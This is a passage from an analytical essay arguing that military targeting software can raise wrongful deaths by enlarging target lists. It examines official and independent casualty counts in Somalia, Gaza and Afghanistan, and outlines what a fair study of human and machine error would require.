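If a force attacks everyone on a list and each attack kills only the person named, software that makes fewer mistakes per name can still increase the number of wrongful deaths by supplying more names.

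| | Analysts alone | Analysts with software |
|---|---|---|
| People attacked | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share who are wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Fighters killed | 80 | 900 |
| Wrong people killed | 20 | 100 |

The error rate has halved from 20% to 10%, but the list has grown from 100 people to 1,000, so the number killed by mistake has risen from 20 to 100. A supporter of the software could reply that the force now kills nine fighters for each person wrongly identified, up from four, which matters if killing 900 fighters ends the war sooner. And if the force would have attacked 1,000 people anyway, it would have killed 200 by mistake at the analysts' error rate, so the software prevented 100 mistaken deaths.

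The argument therefore depends on how many strikes there would have been without the software. By Aviv Kohavi's figures, the Gospel system raised Israel's output of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, an increase of about 730-fold. If the military had attacked all of them, the share of wrong targets would have had to fall by the same factor, for example from 10 per cent to about 0.014 per cent, to keep the number of mistakes the same.

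Maven has increased the pace too. Probasco reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war, and that Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the number of targets Maven could process rose from around 1,000 a day to 5,000 once it included large language models. The force doesn't attack all of these targets.

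### Who counts as an enemy after death

To compare the error rates of machines and people, somebody has to know who the dead were. The force that killed them is usually the first to decide this, often from the same information that led to the strike. If it believed a man was a fighter when it fired, it will probably record him as one.

US forces and outside monitors give very different counts of the civilians killed by American actions in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, of which US forces had confirmed five. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), citing the Guardian, more recently reported that AFRICOM had admitted six deaths and Airwars estimated up to 170. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes when AFRICOM was claiming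 none.

Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. AFRICOM accepts responsibility for a death only if the evidence shows that its strike more likely than not caused it. It applied this test to reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near the town of Jamaame in November 2025 and found the evidence insufficient, as UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports. It confirmed that it carried out strikes there on 14 and 15 November. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area, but they occurred during ground fighting, and its data don't show which side caused each one.

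The test may be reasonable for a single case, but it produces totals that are too low. If ten deaths each had a 40 per cent chance of being AFRICOM's fault, AFRICOM would on average have caused four of them, but its official count would be zero.

### Israel's list of named dead fighters

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database of fighters in Gaza listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so the named fighters made up roughly 17 per cent. The news organisations concluded that about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military said the article's figures were incorrect.

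The true share of fighters among the dead is probably higher than 17 per cent, because the military can't have identified every fighter it killed, and some lay under rubble. The list is still better evidence than the much higher totals Israeli politicians gave, because each entry has a name that somebody can check. One intelligence source said soldiers had reported people they killed as terrorists without establishing who they were.

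The 83 per cent isn't a misidentification rate, because most of those civilians could have died next to a correctly identified fighter or in strikes that were not aimed at a person. The database also listed more than 47,000 people, living or dead, as fighters. That is above the pre-war estimates that make Lavender's reported accuracy look implausible, but the list isn't independent evidence of that accuracy, because the military compiled it, perhaps partly with the same tools.

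### Nearly nine in ten

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents on Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders in north-eastern Afghanistan. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten people killed by its airstrikes were not the intended targets. Critics often quote this share of deaths as if it were the share of drone strikes that hit the wrong person.

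The percentage of the dead who were not the intended target mostly measures how many people died for each intended target killed. If every missile killed the right commander and nine people travelling with him, that percentage would be 90, even though nobody had misidentified anyone. It would be the same whether the nine were his bodyguards or his children.

The leaked figure does show that a "targeted" strike usually killed people nobody had individually selected. According to the source of the leak, the military classified these unintended dead as "enemy killed in action" unless evidence later proved otherwise. Under that rule, a misidentified man stays an enemy in the records, and any error rate calculated from those records will be too low.

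### How mistakes come to light

The military called the Kabul strike "righteous" until reporters visited the scene. Micah Zenko, who studies American drone strikes, told The Intercept that there had been 350 to 400 comparable strikes in Pakistan with no documentary evidence. He said the military changed its story about Kabul only because outsiders had investigated more thoroughly than it had. Relatives and rescuers were the first to dispute Misto's identity. Airwars named the one civilian the Pentagon had acknowledged in Iraq. Five years after a 2018 strike killed a woman and child in Somalia, The Intercept made the Pentagon's inquiry public, according to Pulitzer Center (2023).

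The known errors are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Kabul was full of journalists, and seven of the dead were children, whom nobody could plausibly call fighters. A man of fighting age who dies alone on a rural road is much less likely to attract an investigation, yet targeting software is most likely to mistake people like him for fighters.

Court cases have not supplied the missing evidence. In 2017 Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom SKYNET scored highly, sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria. Both believed they were on a kill list and wanted to challenge it. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claim as speculative but allowed Kareem's to continue. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that could harm national security, and in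 2019 the judge dismissed the rest of the case on that ground. An appeals court ended the case in 2021 for a different reason, finding that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the US had aimed any of the strikes at him, though any evidence of this would have been in the government's files.

### What a fair comparison would need

The safest way to compare people with software is to test both on old files, since nobody would come to harm. An agency could collect cases in which it has since established who the person was, give the same recordings and records to analysts, to software and to analysts with software, and count each group's false alarms and misses. The files would have to include people who are easily mistaken for fighters, and would have to be new to both the analysts and the software's developers. The test would measure how accurate each method is per name, but not whether an army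 that has the software attacks more people.

To compare how often machines and people misidentify targets, the military would have to record for each strike whether software proposed the target, which claims about him came from software, and what a person checked. It would also have to keep the names it rejected, because a method that proposes many wrong names may look accurate if reviewers remove them. Investigators who don't know how the military chose the target should then establish who died. They should examine a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about, and compare strikes made under similar rules and time pressure.

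Such a study would need to examine about 430 strikes of each kind to distinguish reliably between error rates of 10 per cent and 5 per cent. The figures Al Jazeera cites add up to 460 American strikes in Somalia since Trump first took office in 2017, barely enough for one group even if investigators could identify everyone who died.
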